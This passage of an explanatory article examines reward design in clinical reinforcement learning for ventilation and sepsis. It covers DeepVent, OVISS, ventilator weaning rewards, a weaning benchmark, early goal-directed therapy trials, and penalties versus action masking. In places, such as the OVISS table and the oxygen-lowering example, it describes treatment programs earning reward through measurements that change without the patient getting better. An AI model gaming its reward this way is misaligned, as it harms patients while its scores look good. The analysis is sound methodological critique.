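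A prediction model also learns correlations that can mislead. For example, extra fluid can dilute the urea in a patient's blood and so lower the predicted risk even if the kidneys haven't recovered. The program doesn't seem to have relied on this, since the recommended amount of fluid fell, but a designer would need to check for similar effects with every input that the treatments can change.

The study also found that learning from survival alone can make treatment look harmful, because sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often. This happens when the program cannot distinguish them from healthier patients in the same state. With survival as the reward, the estimated value of a policy of no vasopressors and minimal fluid was not statistically different from that of the clinicians' policy. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues reduced the bias by grouping patients more carefully.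 A designer who drops all sub-goals avoids bad surrogates but still faces this bias.

### DeepVent and the severity score

DeepVent's intermediate reward follows changes in nine measurements from the APACHE II severity score: temperature, mean blood pressure, heart rate, blood pH, sodium, potassium, creatinine, white cell count and level of consciousness. A ventilator has little direct effect on sodium or white cell count, but it can change blood pH quickly because larger breaths clear more carbon dioxide. The more harmful policy in the ARDS Network trial kept pH normal in this way.

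DeepVent nevertheless chose mostly breaths of 5 to 7.5 millilitres per kilogram. Kondrup and colleagues attribute this to its cautious learning algorithm, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records. A comparison program with a less cautious algorithm often recommended more than 15 millilitres per kilogram.

The printed reward formula is the new APACHE II score minus the old one, divided by the score's full range. Higher APACHE II scores mean sicker patients, so this formula rewards deterioration. Kondrup and colleagues describe the reward as encouraging improvement, which suggests an error in the printed formula. Anyone who wants to reuse it should check the code first.

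Kondrup and colleagues trained DeepVent with a discount factor of γ = 0.75, so early decisions would have depended mainly on the sub-goal, the severity score, despite its small reward. At the first of 18 steps, the final reward of 1 for survival is discounted to less than 0.01, while a one-point change in the score changes the immediate reward by about 0.02. The estimated values of around 0.7 for survival would be impossible with that discount over 18 steps, so the evaluation presumably used a higher γ. The added reward produced a small gain on that evaluation, which is weak evidence that the nine measurements track survival when ventilator settings change.

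### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock first with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add a second one, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a program to decide each hour whether to start it. The study, known as OVISS, used 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to derive the rule and 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals to test it. The reward combined hospital mortality with changes in four measurements. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website about critical care research, gives the points:

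| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient survives the hour | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Mean blood pressure rises from below 65 mmHg to at least 65 over the next four hours | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |
| Patient dies (applied to the last hour) | −20 |

In the test hospitals, the program would have recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it. It would also have recommended starting the drug a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. In hours when clinicians' decisions matched the program's, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

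Part of the preference for vasopressin may come from the reward itself. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets clinicians reduce norepinephrine, so starting it can earn two of the points in the table even if the patient is no better off. The norepinephrine dose also affects the SOFA score, so reducing it could earn three more. A program with access to 546C88 could have collected points for lower norepinephrine in the same way. The Bottom Line notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in mortality, but they didn't test starting times chosen for each patient.

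The Bottom Line objects that the overlapping time windows count some improvements more than once. If each hour's reward covers the next six hours, a lasting one-point fall in SOFA earns 3 points in each of six successive hours, and the total of 18 is nearly as large as the penalty for death. Because patients also earn a point for each hour they survive, one who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies after 44, leaving aside the points for other measurements.

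The lower odds of death are better evidence than a higher reward, because mortality doesn't depend on how the designer set the points. But the result was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues gave the reward components equal weight or used two-hour steps. With γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1. Clinicians may also have matched the rule more often in patients who were likely to survive for reasons missing from the records. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the result if it raised both the likelihood of matching the rule and mortality by a little over 45%. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS doesn't show reinforcement learning makes these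 decisions better than clinicians.

OVISS offers some evidence against fixed criteria. Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested three simple rules for starting vasopressin: when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and when mean pressure is below 65 mmHg at least 12 hours after shock begins. All three were associated with higher odds of death than clinicians' own decisions. Yet the program learned its more flexible rule from a reward that still includes the 65 mmHg threshold.

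### Questions for each candidate

Suppose a designer wants to reward normal oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen, for the 82-year-old man on the ventilator. These questions would help decide whether it is a suitable sub-goal:

- Which of the program's actions can change the measurement, and how? More oxygen in the air raises saturation without any improvement in the lungs. Higher PEEP can reopen parts of the lung that have collapsed. Larger breaths may raise saturation while they injure the lungs. The same reading can follow from all of these.
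- Has a randomised trial changed the measurement with these treatments and counted deaths? If it compared two target ranges, it can help the designer choose between them but doesn't justify a reward for going beyond both.
- What harm could the treatments do before the measurement shows it? Kondrup and colleagues mention oxygen toxicity, and they cite studies that link high PEEP to inflammation and air leaking around the lungs. A reward for saturation would need something else to represent those harms.
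- At what point should further improvement stop earning a reward? If the man's saturation is already adequate, the program shouldn't gain anything by giving him more oxygen.
- What happens if the designer removes the sub-goal and trains again? If the recommended oxygen changes a great deal but estimated survival hardly moves, the designer's belief about saturation is determining the treatment, and the records provide little support for it.

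## Turning a hospital guideline into rewards in ventilator weaning

Weaning a patient from a ventilator means reducing the machine's support until staff can remove the breathing tube, a step called extubation. Long ventilation can lead to pneumonia, delirium and dependence on sedatives, but a patient who comes off too early may need the tube back within two or three days and then stay in intensive care even longer. Before extubation, clinicians check that the illness has eased and the patient is stable. They also run spontaneous breathing trials, in which the patient breathes with little or no help.

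Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, trained a program to decide when to take patients off the ventilator and how deeply to sedate them. They wanted recommendations fitted to each patient, partly because clinicians disagree about the best weaning protocol, but they used one hospital's guideline to build the reward. Although the paper is old for this field, it shows how a guideline's thresholds become part of a reward, and researchers still build on its design.

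### The guideline and the records

Clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania supplied six criteria for extubation:

| Criterion | Limit | Where it enters the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate (breaths per minute) | at most 30 | score for stable vital signs |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | at most 130 | score for stable vital signs |
| Arterial pH | at least 7.3 | score for stable vital signs |
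| PEEP (cm of water) | at most 8 | penalty when the ventilator comes off |
| Oxygen saturation | at least 88% | penalty when the ventilator comes off |
| Inspired oxygen | at most 50% | penalty when the ventilator comes off |

Room air is 21% oxygen, so a patient who needs more than 50% still depends heavily on the extra supply.

Prasad and colleagues started with 8,860 admissions of ventilated adults in the MIMIC-III database and kept those in which the patient spent more than 24 hours on the ventilator and left hospital alive. That left 1,800 admissions for training and 664 for testing. They excluded patients who died because they judged that those deaths were largely due to factors beyond weaning. Failure in this study therefore means long ventilation, an unsuccessful breathing trial or having the breathing tube put back in.

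This choice removes survival from both the reward and the data. If early extubation contributed to some of the deaths, the program could not learn that from these records. Researchers also could not use them to check whether patients extubated on more than 50% oxygen die more often.

Every ten minutes, the program decides whether the patient should be on or off the ventilator and at which of four sedation levels, which makes eight possible actions. It bases the decision on 32 items about the patient, including age, weight, vital signs, ventilator settings, current sedation and the number of intubations so far. Staff measure some items only every few hours, so Prasad and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate most of the missing values from nearby measurements and related signals.

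### The reward, term by term

The reward at each step is the sum of three parts: one for vital signs, one for time off the ventilator and one for time on it. Seven constants, *C*₁ to *C*₇, set how much each component counts. The part for vital signs is

$$C_1\sum_v\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_t-v_{\min})}}-\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_t-v_{\max})}}+\frac12\right]-C_2\max\left(0,\ \frac{|v_{t+1}-v_t|}{v_t}-0.2\right)$$

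Here *v* is a vital sign such as heart rate, and *v*min and *v*max are the ends of its desired range. The bracketed expression is close to 1.5 when the measurement is well inside a wide range and close to 0.5 when it is far outside. The program therefore receives about *C*₁ more reward at every step for a patient whose heart rate is well inside the range than for one whose heart rate is far too high. Prasad and colleagues call this a penalty for leaving the range, although the printed formula gives a smaller reward instead.

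The curve is smooth, but in ordinary units it is very steep for some measurements and almost flat for others. A rise in heart rate from 125 to 135 lowers the reward by nearly the whole *C*₁. A fall in pH from 7.4 to 7.1 is far more alarming, but lowers it by less than a tenth of *C*₁. Unless Prasad and colleagues rescaled the measurements first, the heart rate limit acts almost as a hard cutoff and the pH limit has little effect.

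The second half of the formula penalises any change of more than 20% between consecutive measurements, including improvements such as a racing heart slowing from 150 to 110 in ten minutes. The term can never apply to pH, because a 20% fall from 7.4 would take it to 5.9, which nobody survives.

The other two parts depend on whether the patient was on the ventilator before and after the step:

| Before | After | Reward |
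|---|---|---|
| on | off | *C*₃ − *C*₅ × number of unmet criteria |
| off | off | *C*₄ − *C*₅ × number of unmet criteria |
| on | on | *C*₆ |
| off | on | −*C*₇ |

*C*₃ is a large bonus for extubation, and *C*₇ is the penalty for putting a patient on the ventilator, or back on it. *C*₆ must be negative, since Prasad and colleagues intend each additional hour on the ventilator to reduce the reward. In a conference talk on the same work, they also listed failed breathing trials among the things to penalise. The formula has no separate term for these, so a failed trial counts only if the record shows the patient going off the ventilator and back on.

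*C*₅ adds the guideline's three oxygenation criteria to the reward: inspired oxygen, oxygen saturation and PEEP. It applies a fixed penalty for each criterion the patient doesn't meet, regardless of how far the patient is from meeting it. A patient on 51% oxygen gets the same penalty as one on 90%, and a patient on 50% gets none.

### When a penalty works as a rule

Under a penalty, the program can still extubate a patient who misses a criterion if the gain outweighs the penalty. A large enough penalty rules this out in practice.

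Suppose a patient meets every criterion except inspired oxygen, which is at 55%. The program can extubate now or wait *k* steps until the patient needs only 50%. Let *c* be the cost of each step on the ventilator compared with a step off it, and *p* the penalty for one unmet criterion, charged once. Extubating now may also raise the risk of reintubation by Δ*q*, and a reintubation costs *L* in total, counting the charge itself and the extra ventilation that follows. If all other rewards are equal and there is no discounting, extubating now scores higher than waiting when

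$$p < kc - \Delta q\,L$$

The right-hand side is the ventilator loss avoided minus the expected loss from the added reintubation risk. Prasad and colleagues give no values for their constants, so these numbers are only illustrative. A wait of six hours is 36 steps. If each step on the ventilator subtracts 0.1 from the reward, extubating now avoids a loss of 3.6. If it also adds two percentage points to the risk of a reintubation that subtracts 20, the expected loss is 0.4. The program will therefore extubate now if the penalty is below 3.2, so at 55% oxygen it would extubate with a penalty of 2 but not with a penalty of 5.

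The same calculation for four patients, all on 55% oxygen, shows what the penalty does to differences between them:

| Patient | Wait until 50% oxygen | Added reintubation risk | Break-even penalty | Penalty 0 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 hours | 2 points | 3.2 | extubate | extubate | wait |
| B | 6 hours | 10 points | 1.6 | extubate | wait | wait |
| C | 24 hours | 2 points | 14.0 | extubate | extubate | extubate |
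| D | 6 hours | 20 points | −0.4 | wait | wait | wait |

Patient D stays on the ventilator even without a penalty, because reintubation would lose too much reward. With a penalty of 2, the program still treats A and B differently according to their risk. With a penalty of 5, it makes A, B and D all wait. It would do the same for a patient with no added risk, since a six-hour wait reduces the reward by only 3.6. Once *p* is greater than *kc*, the program delays extubation regardless of what it has learned about a patient's risk of reintubation. The 50% limit is then a fixed rule for every patient with that wait or a shorter one.

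Patient C is the best case for the design. A clinician who followed the guideline strictly would keep C on the ventilator for another day, but the program takes C off even with a penalty of 5. The harms of ventilation can outweigh a soft penalty, and this matters most when the wait is long, because those harms add up.

Discounting limits this flexibility. If γ is 0.99 per ten-minute step, a deduction of 0.1 at every future step adds up to at most 10, however long the patient stays on the ventilator. A penalty greater than 10 plus the extubation bonus would therefore always outweigh the deductions for waiting.

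It is also unclear how often the penalty applies. Prasad and colleagues describe it as a penalty for failing the criteria during extubation, but their printed formula applies it at every step off the ventilator while a criterion remains unmet. If patient A's need for extra oxygen lasted six hours after extubation, the penalty would apply 36 times. Extubating now would then score higher only if the penalty were below about 0.09. For patient C the figure would be just under 0.1, because a longer wait increases both the number of penalties and the benefit of extubating now. Under this reading, a penalty of 2 would keep all four patients on the ventilator, and the argument from patient C would fail.

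The score for vital signs can work in a similar way. Suppose a patient would breathe 35 times a minute for some hours after extubation but 20 times a minute on the ventilator. Each step over the limit of 30 loses almost *C*₁, while each step off the ventilator gains *c*. If *C*₁ is larger than *c*, the rewards favor keeping this patient on the ventilator for as long as the fast breathing would last, even if the patient could cope with it.

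### What the policy recommended

Prasad and colleagues trained the program with fitted Q-iteration. In each round, the computer calculates Bellman update targets for a sample of recorded steps, fits a prediction model to them and uses that model to calculate better targets in the next round. They tried both a collection of decision trees and a neural network as the model, and the estimates settled after about 60 rounds with each.

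Both policies matched the hospital's ventilator decisions in roughly 85% of steps. For sedation, the tree-based policy matched the hospital's choice in 58% of steps and the neural network in only 28%, barely better than picking one of the four levels at random. Prasad and colleagues suspected that the network had overfitted, meaning that it had learned chance patterns in the training data, and they analysed only the tree-based policy further.

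Agreement of 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because ten-minute steps make high agreement easy. The test set has about 750 steps per admission, and most patients go on or off the ventilator only a few times. A rule that never changed a patient's ventilation status would agree with the hospital in more than 99% of steps. Yu, Ren and Dong (2020), in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, reused the three-part reward and reported over 99% agreement on ventilation for both of their algorithms. Their programs receive the patient's current ventilation status as an input, so copying it would be nearly enough to reach that figure.

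The policy of Prasad and colleagues disagreed with the hospital in 15% of steps, or about 19 hours of an average test admission. During those hours, it would have had the patient off the ventilator when the hospital kept the patient on it, or the reverse. This is where the policy might improve on clinicians or do harm, and an agreement rate doesn't show which.

### Fewer reintubations where the policy agreed with the hospital

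Prasad and colleagues therefore compared patient outcomes, sorting the 664 test admissions into six groups by how often the policy's actions differed from the hospital's. In the group with perfect agreement, no patient needed reintubation. The average number of reintubations generally rose with disagreement, and some patients in the group with the most disagreement were intubated as many as seven times. They concluded that, on average, the policy's recommendations were better than clinical practice at controlling vital signs and avoiding reintubation.

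The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the groups contain different patients. Someone with weak muscles and recurring pneumonia is more likely to need the tube back no matter when it is removed. That patient's record is also unusual, so the policy's choices are less likely to match the hospital's. Illness could therefore cause both the disagreement and the reintubations. Longer admissions also contain more steps at which the policy and the hospital can differ, and more time in which a patient can need the tube again.

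The reward and the grouping might even guarantee that the first group has no reintubations. The reward includes a penalty, *C*₇, for putting a patient back on the ventilator, which makes the policy less likely to recommend it. If the policy never recommends reintubation, every admission in which staff reintubated the patient contains at least one disagreement and can't belong to the group with perfect agreement. That group would then have no reintubations even if the policy's advice on extubation were worthless.

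A fairer comparison would need patients who were similar at the moment of decision, some extubated when the policy advised it and others earlier or later. Even then, differences missing from the records could bias the comparison. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that a fair evaluation has to correct for bias from the timing of clinicians' interventions. For example, a successful extubation at noon shows that the patient was ready by noon, but not whether they were ready at six that morning.

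### Grading a policy by its own criteria

The average reward was also highest in the group with perfect agreement and fell as disagreement grew. Prasad and colleagues say this average mainly reflects whether vital signs stayed in the desired ranges and whether patients met certain criteria at extubation. Those ranges and criteria come from the hospital's table. The program learned to choose actions that score well on them, so admissions in which staff took the same actions should score well too.

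An evaluation is circular when the designer's criteria set both what the program learns and how the result is judged. It can show that training worked, but not that the criteria were right. If the designers had used a limit of 40% inspired oxygen instead of 50%, the program would have learned to wait longer, and admissions in which staff also waited would have earned the highest rewards. The evaluation would then have favoured the 40% policy just as it favoured the 50% one. Both limits are in use. Chang and Kuo (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, quote the Pennsylvania criteria alongside a standard of at least 90% saturation on at most 40% oxygen.

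Reintubation is a better test than average reward because it matters to patients regardless of what the guideline says. It isn't fully independent of the reward either, since the reward penalises it, but there is nothing wrong with rewarding a real outcome and then measuring it. The weakness of the reintubation result is the comparison between groups.

Chang and Kuo's benchmark, a strong example of circularity, compares seven learning algorithms on a simulated patient built from intensive care records. At each hourly step, a program chooses the inspired oxygen and the ventilator's breathing rate. The simulation then finds similar moments in past records where staff made the same choice, and uses what happened next to generate the patient's new heart rate, breathing rate and saturation. A clinician can therefore trace a predicted response to the patients behind it, which is an advantage over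 many simulators.

Chang and Kuo use the extubation guideline in three ways. The program gains 10 points when the patient meets it and loses 10 when the patient doesn't. The simulation ends successfully once the patient has met it for six hours in a row. One of the main results is the share of simulated patients who meet it, which they call the extubation meet rate. The simulation doesn't include removing the tube, so it can't show whether a patient who met the guideline could have breathed unaided.

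For the most severely ill simulated patients, based on test records from MIMIC-IV, the results were:

| Policy | Patients meeting the guideline | Average time to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician policy | 39% | 55.4 hours |
| Imitation of clinicians | 92% | 19.7 hours |
| Double DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm | 95% | 16.0 hours |

Chang and Kuo conclude that such programs outperform the physician policy, especially for very ill patients. The middle row casts doubt on this, because the imitation program, which learned only to copy clinicians, beat the physician policy by 53 percentage points, and reinforcement learning added just three more. This is probably because the physician policy picks actions at random according to how often clinicians chose them, whereas the imitation program tends to pick the most common one. Switching randomly between the habits of many doctors could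 do worse than any one of those doctors would.

The definition of severity adds to the gap. Chang and Kuo classified starting states as high, medium or low severity according to the rewards in the training records. A "high-severity" patient is therefore one whose record scored badly on the same criteria, so a low score for the physician policy in that group is partly a result of how the group was defined.

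The programs also control some of what the guideline measures. A program can meet the limit on inspired oxygen by turning the oxygen down. In Chang and Kuo's example, it does this in stages, and by hour 20 the patient has met all the criteria for six hours. Lowering the oxygen while saturation holds is a normal part of weaning, so this isn't necessarily a trick. But the meet rate counts a patient who barely reaches 88% saturation on 50% oxygen the same as one who has 97% on 30%, although the second is much more likely to be ready.

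Chang and Kuo also tested five versions of the reward. With one algorithm, removing the intermediate rewards for vital signs shortened the average time to meet the guideline from 19.9 to 16.2 hours in the high-severity test. This may be because having three vital signs in range earns one point an hour, which cancels the one-point penalty for each hour that passes, so a program with a stable patient loses little by waiting. Raising the reward for meeting the guideline from 10 to 100 made several algorithms faster, but it led to more actions that had no precedent in similar records, and fewer patients met the guideline. All five versions retain some of the clinical limits, and Chang and Kuo judge all five by the guideline, so the comparison can show how to meet the guideline fastest but not whether meeting it helps patients. Randomised trials of weaning protocols are better suited to testing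 whether it does.

### Evidence from the measurements the policy used

Prasad and colleagues also supported their policy by training a second set of decision trees to reproduce its recommendations, then ranking the patient measurements by how much the trees relied on them. The five highest-ranked vital signs and settings were the oxygen pressure in arterial blood, arterial pH, inspired oxygen, oxygen flow and PEEP. Three of these are in the hospital's table, which Prasad and colleagues present as agreement with typical protocol.

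The match on inspired oxygen and PEEP is weak evidence. A program penalized for extubating above 50% oxygen has to use the oxygen setting to avoid the penalty. Both are also ventilator settings, so the trees may simply use them to identify who is on the ventilator. The match on pH is stronger evidence if the formula used ordinary units, because the reward then hardly depended on pH and the program must have learned its importance from the records.

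The rest of the ranking gives some support to the claim that the policy is more than a restatement of the table. Heart rate, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation ranked fairly low, even though all three were in the reward. Prasad and colleagues suggest that other measurements carry the same information, as arterial oxygen pressure does for saturation. Age and weight, which aren't in the table, played a significant role. The researchers expected weight to matter for sedative doses and age for the speed of recovery.

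A policy that uses age can still apply the 50% limit to everyone. It might use age only to predict how soon a patient will reach 50%, and extubate at that point. To tell whether it applies the same limit to everyone, we would need to know how often it recommends extubation for patients who miss a criterion, and whether those patients have something in common. Prasad and colleagues don't report this.

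### Sensitivity to the weights

Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that "the current methods display considerable sensitivity to the relative weighting of various components" of the reward. In their talk, they list controlling this sensitivity first among future directions. In later work, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez used past records to restrict which weights a designer may choose.

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, give an idea of how much the weights matter. They mainly aimed to infer the weights from clinicians' decisions, but they also trained policies on the same three-part reward with weights fixed in advance. With all seven weights equal, the policy agreed with clinicians on ventilation in 99.6% of steps. With three sets of random weights, agreement fell to between 35% and 46%. Age, heart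 rate and respiratory rate were the most important measurements with equal weights, while inspired oxygen ranked first with each random set. A designer could therefore make a policy appear to confirm or disregard the oxygenation criteria by changing the weights and leaving the thresholds alone.

Yu, Liu and Zhao also kept the plus sign in front of *C*₆ and restricted every weight to between 0 and 1. As written, their formula rewards the program for keeping patients on the ventilator, although they describe the term as a cost. The policy with equal weights still matched clinicians almost perfectly, which is another reason not to treat agreement as proof of a sound reward.

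In the four-patient illustration, raising the penalty from 2 to 5 kept patient A on the ventilator for six more hours. Prasad and colleagues published the thresholds and the shape of the formula but not the seven constants. Without the constants, a clinician can't tell whether 50% oxygen is one consideration among many in the policy or a limit that no patient may exceed.

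## Deciding which criteria should stay fixed

Applying the same limit to every patient is sometimes justified. Some treatments are dangerous for nearly anyone in a given condition, and some procedures may work because staff follow them every time. For each criterion in a protocol, a designer has to decide whether to enforce it, reward it or leave it out. Randomised trials of weaning and sepsis protocols can inform that decision, but their results differ.

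### Weaning protocols and shorter ventilation

Cochrane's *The usefulness of weaning protocols* combines 17 trials, with 2,434 patients, that compared weaning patients from ventilators by protocol with usual practice. Clinicians followed the protocol in 13 trials, and a computer automatically reduced the ventilator's support in the other four. Protocols shortened total time on the ventilator by an average of 26% (95% confidence interval 13% to 37%) and the stay in intensive care by 11%, with no additional harms.

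These trials support having a protocol but not any particular threshold, because their criteria for starting to wean varied considerably. The size of the benefit varied too, and neurosurgical patients did not benefit. The effect on survival is unclear. *ARDS Clinical Practice Guideline 2021* estimates 10 more hospital deaths per 1,000 patients with protocols, with a plausible range from 30 fewer to 57 more.

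Protocols probably help because they make staff check regularly whether each patient is ready to come off the ventilator. The check can still be individual. In a spontaneous breathing trial, for example, every patient goes through the same procedure, but the result depends on how well that patient breathes.

Trials in children suggest that a weaning protocol's details affect whether it shortens ventilation. *Ventilation‐Weaning Protocols in Children Admitted to Pediatric Intensive Care Units* describes one trial in which daily checks and a breathing test shortened ventilation by 1.2 days. Another trial of a similar protocol found no difference from usual care. Its staff reduced the ventilator settings to minimal levels before assessing readiness, and the reviewers suspect that this extra requirement prolonged ventilation. The evidence from the second trial is of very low certainty, but it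 illustrates how a strict entry criterion could cancel the benefit of regular checks.

### Early goal-directed therapy for sepsis

Early goal-directed therapy (EGDT) is a six-hour protocol for severe sepsis and septic shock with fixed numerical targets. ClinCalc's *Rivers 2001 Brief Summary* (2013) lists four:

- a central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart) of 8 to 12 mmHg
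- a mean blood pressure above 65 mmHg
- a central venous oxygen saturation above 70%
- a haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) above 30%

Central venous oxygen saturation shows how much oxygen is left in the blood returning to the heart. Washington University Emergency Medicine (2018) reports that when this saturation was below 70%, staff transfused red cells until the haematocrit reached 30%. If the saturation was still too low, they gave dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, and adjusted the dose until the saturation reached 70%.

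*Early goal-directed therapy in the treatment of severe sepsis and septic shock* (2001) tested the protocol in one emergency department and reported a large fall in deaths. Patients treated under it also had higher venous saturation and lower lactate over the following days. A designer who read this trial would have had good reason to reward the four targets.

Three larger trials then repeated the comparison. ProCESS ran in 31 American emergency departments (summarised by Cabrera and Pinsky, 2015, in *Management of septic shock*). ARISE ran at 51 sites in five countries (covered by NEJM Journal Watch). ProMISe ran in 56 English hospitals (reported by Mouncey, Osborn and colleagues, 2015, in *Trial of early, goal-directed resuscitation for septic shock*).

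| Trial | Patients | Deaths with EGDT | Deaths with usual care | Deaths counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 trial | 263 | 30.5% | 46.5% | in hospital |
| ProCESS | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% | in hospital, up to 60 days |
| ARISE | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% | within 90 days |
| ProMISe | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% | within 90 days |

In a third ProCESS group, clinicians followed a simpler protocol that did not require a central venous catheter. The death rate in that group was 18.2%, not significantly different from the rate in either of the other groups.

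The later trials don't prove that the 2001 result was wrong, because both the patients and their usual care had changed. Patients in the 2001 trial started with a venous saturation of about 50%. In ProMISe, the first reading under EGDT averaged 70%, so a typical patient was already at the target. Before randomisation, ProMISe patients had also received antibiotics, and the usual-care group in ProCESS had received an average of 2.1 litres of fluid. The later results therefore apply to hospitals that already recognise and treat sepsis early, where adding the EGDT targets had no detectable effect on survival, although ProMISe alone could not exclude a relative reduction in deaths of up to 15%.

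The trials tested the targets as a package, so a designer can't tell from the results which ones are useless. The trials also don't show that individual judgement is better than a protocol, since usual care did no better than EGDT. But they do weaken the case for rewarding the targets. Rewarding a program for reaching them would have encouraged more treatment, as the protocol did in ProMISe, where clinicians gave fluids, vasopressors and transfusions more intensively, at higher cost. Yet after six hours, mean blood pressure, central venous pressure and haemoglobin were similar in both groups among the patients who had them measured.

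### Rules, rewards and neither

A criterion is suitable as a rule if breaking it would seriously harm nearly every patient it covers or violate a patient's rights. Clinicians should also be able to list the exceptions in advance, and the data available at the time of the decision have to show whether the rule applies.

A criterion belongs in the reward if clinicians would trade it against other aims and there is evidence that treatments which improve the measurement also improve the final outcome. If a criterion suits neither the rules nor the reward, the designer can leave it out of both but keep the measurement as an input. The program can then use a low venous saturation to judge how ill a patient is without being rewarded for raising it to 70%.

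| Criterion | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No ventilator for a patient who has refused one | Rule | Better odds of survival don't justify overriding a refusal |
| No maximum-rate fluids for a patient already overloaded with fluid | Rule, with listed exceptions | More fluid harms nearly everyone in this condition |
| Daily check of readiness to breathe unaided | Rule for staff | Protocols with such checks have shortened ventilation |
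| Fewer days on the ventilator | Reward | Patients benefit, but might accept more days for a better chance of survival |
| Venous saturation above 70% in septic shock | Input only | Three large trials of a protocol with this target found no benefit |
| At most 50% inspired oxygen before extubation | Input, or a small reward | The weaning trials did not test this limit |

It is harder to decide whether criteria for blood pressure should stay fixed. *Artificial intelligence in health care* supports the view of the AI Clinician's designers that no single target suits every patient with sepsis. But almost any patient whom staff are trying to save needs treatment at a mean pressure of 40 mmHg. A designer could set a rule for such extreme values and let the program learn what to do within the ordinary range.

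Hospitals may also have to follow a criterion regardless of the evidence. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* discusses an American quality measure for sepsis care and notes that evidence is limited for some of the steps the measure requires. A program can follow such a step without a reward that counts compliance as a benefit to the patient.

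### Why a large penalty is a poor prohibition

The earlier example of a patient who refuses a ventilator showed that a program will accept a penalty in exchange for a larger gain. Likewise, with survival worth +100 and death −100, a penalty of 50 doesn't prevent an action that seems to raise the chance of survival by 30 percentage points, because that increase is worth 60. Without discounting, a penalty *P* prevents the action only if

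$$P > 200\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the increase in the chance of survival that the program expects.

That expectation can be badly wrong for the actions a designer wants to forbid. If clinicians rarely give a dangerous dose, the records contain few examples of it. Suppose five patients in a certain state received the dose, each with a 50% chance of survival. There is about a 3% chance that all five survive, in which case the program will estimate a return of +100 when the true value is 0. Even after a penalty of 50, the dose looks better than a well-tested treatment with 70% survival, which is worth 40. Among 1,000 such combinations of state and action, about 31 would have this perfect record. Because the program searches for the highest estimate, it is likely to pick some of them.

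Discounting also makes the same penalty more effective early in the record than late. With γ = 0.99 and 18 decisions, the gain of 60 is worth about 51 at the first decision and the full 60 at the last. A penalty of 55 would therefore prevent the action in the first half of the record but not in the second.

A penalty above 200 would outweigh any possible gain in survival, but not necessarily the sum of all the other rewards. A penalty that large can also distort what the program learns about safe actions. If one model estimates the values of many doses together, a huge penalty for the highest dose may lower its estimates for the doses just below.

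The alternative, called masking, is to remove the action from the program's choices. The designer defines a set of allowed actions, *A*(*s*), for each state. In the Bellman update, the best next action comes from *A*(*s*′) instead of all possible actions.

The program then recommends the best action in *A*(*s*). Restricting only the recommendation would not be enough, because the values of earlier actions would still be calculated as if the program could use a forbidden treatment later. Some ventilator programs similarly limit how far a setting can change in one step.

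The program can't override a mask, however strong the evidence against it, so clinicians need a way to overrule the limit when it is wrong for a patient.

Some methods limit the average number of violations, which places them between a penalty and a mask. A policy that gives one forbidden dose per 1,000 decisions on average could meet such a limit and still kill a patient. Zhao warns that a limit on the average may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and that it may be necessary to restrict individual actions.

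### Dangerous doses and the AI Clinician

The original AI Clinician already had a kind of mask. Komorowski and colleagues restricted it to decisions that clinicians made relatively often, and presented this as a safety measure. The restriction keeps the program from recommending treatments with little data, but it can't exclude a harmful practice that is common.

In a later project, members of the AI Clinician's team at Imperial College London worked with safety specialists at the University of York. University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) recounts that Yan Jia, one of the York researchers, identified a potential hazard: the program had no hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous decisions. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, then defined four such decisions and counted how often clinicians had made them:

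| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Share of cases in which clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 mmHg | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Mean blood pressure at most 55 mmHg and central venous pressure at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 54% |
| Mean blood pressure at least 75 mmHg, central venous pressure at least 15 mmHg and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 37% |

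Festor and colleagues penalized decisions that were unsafe by these definitions instead of forbidding them. They set the penalty at 30 points per unsafe decision by trial and error and retrained the program. Across 984,269 recorded decision points, clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

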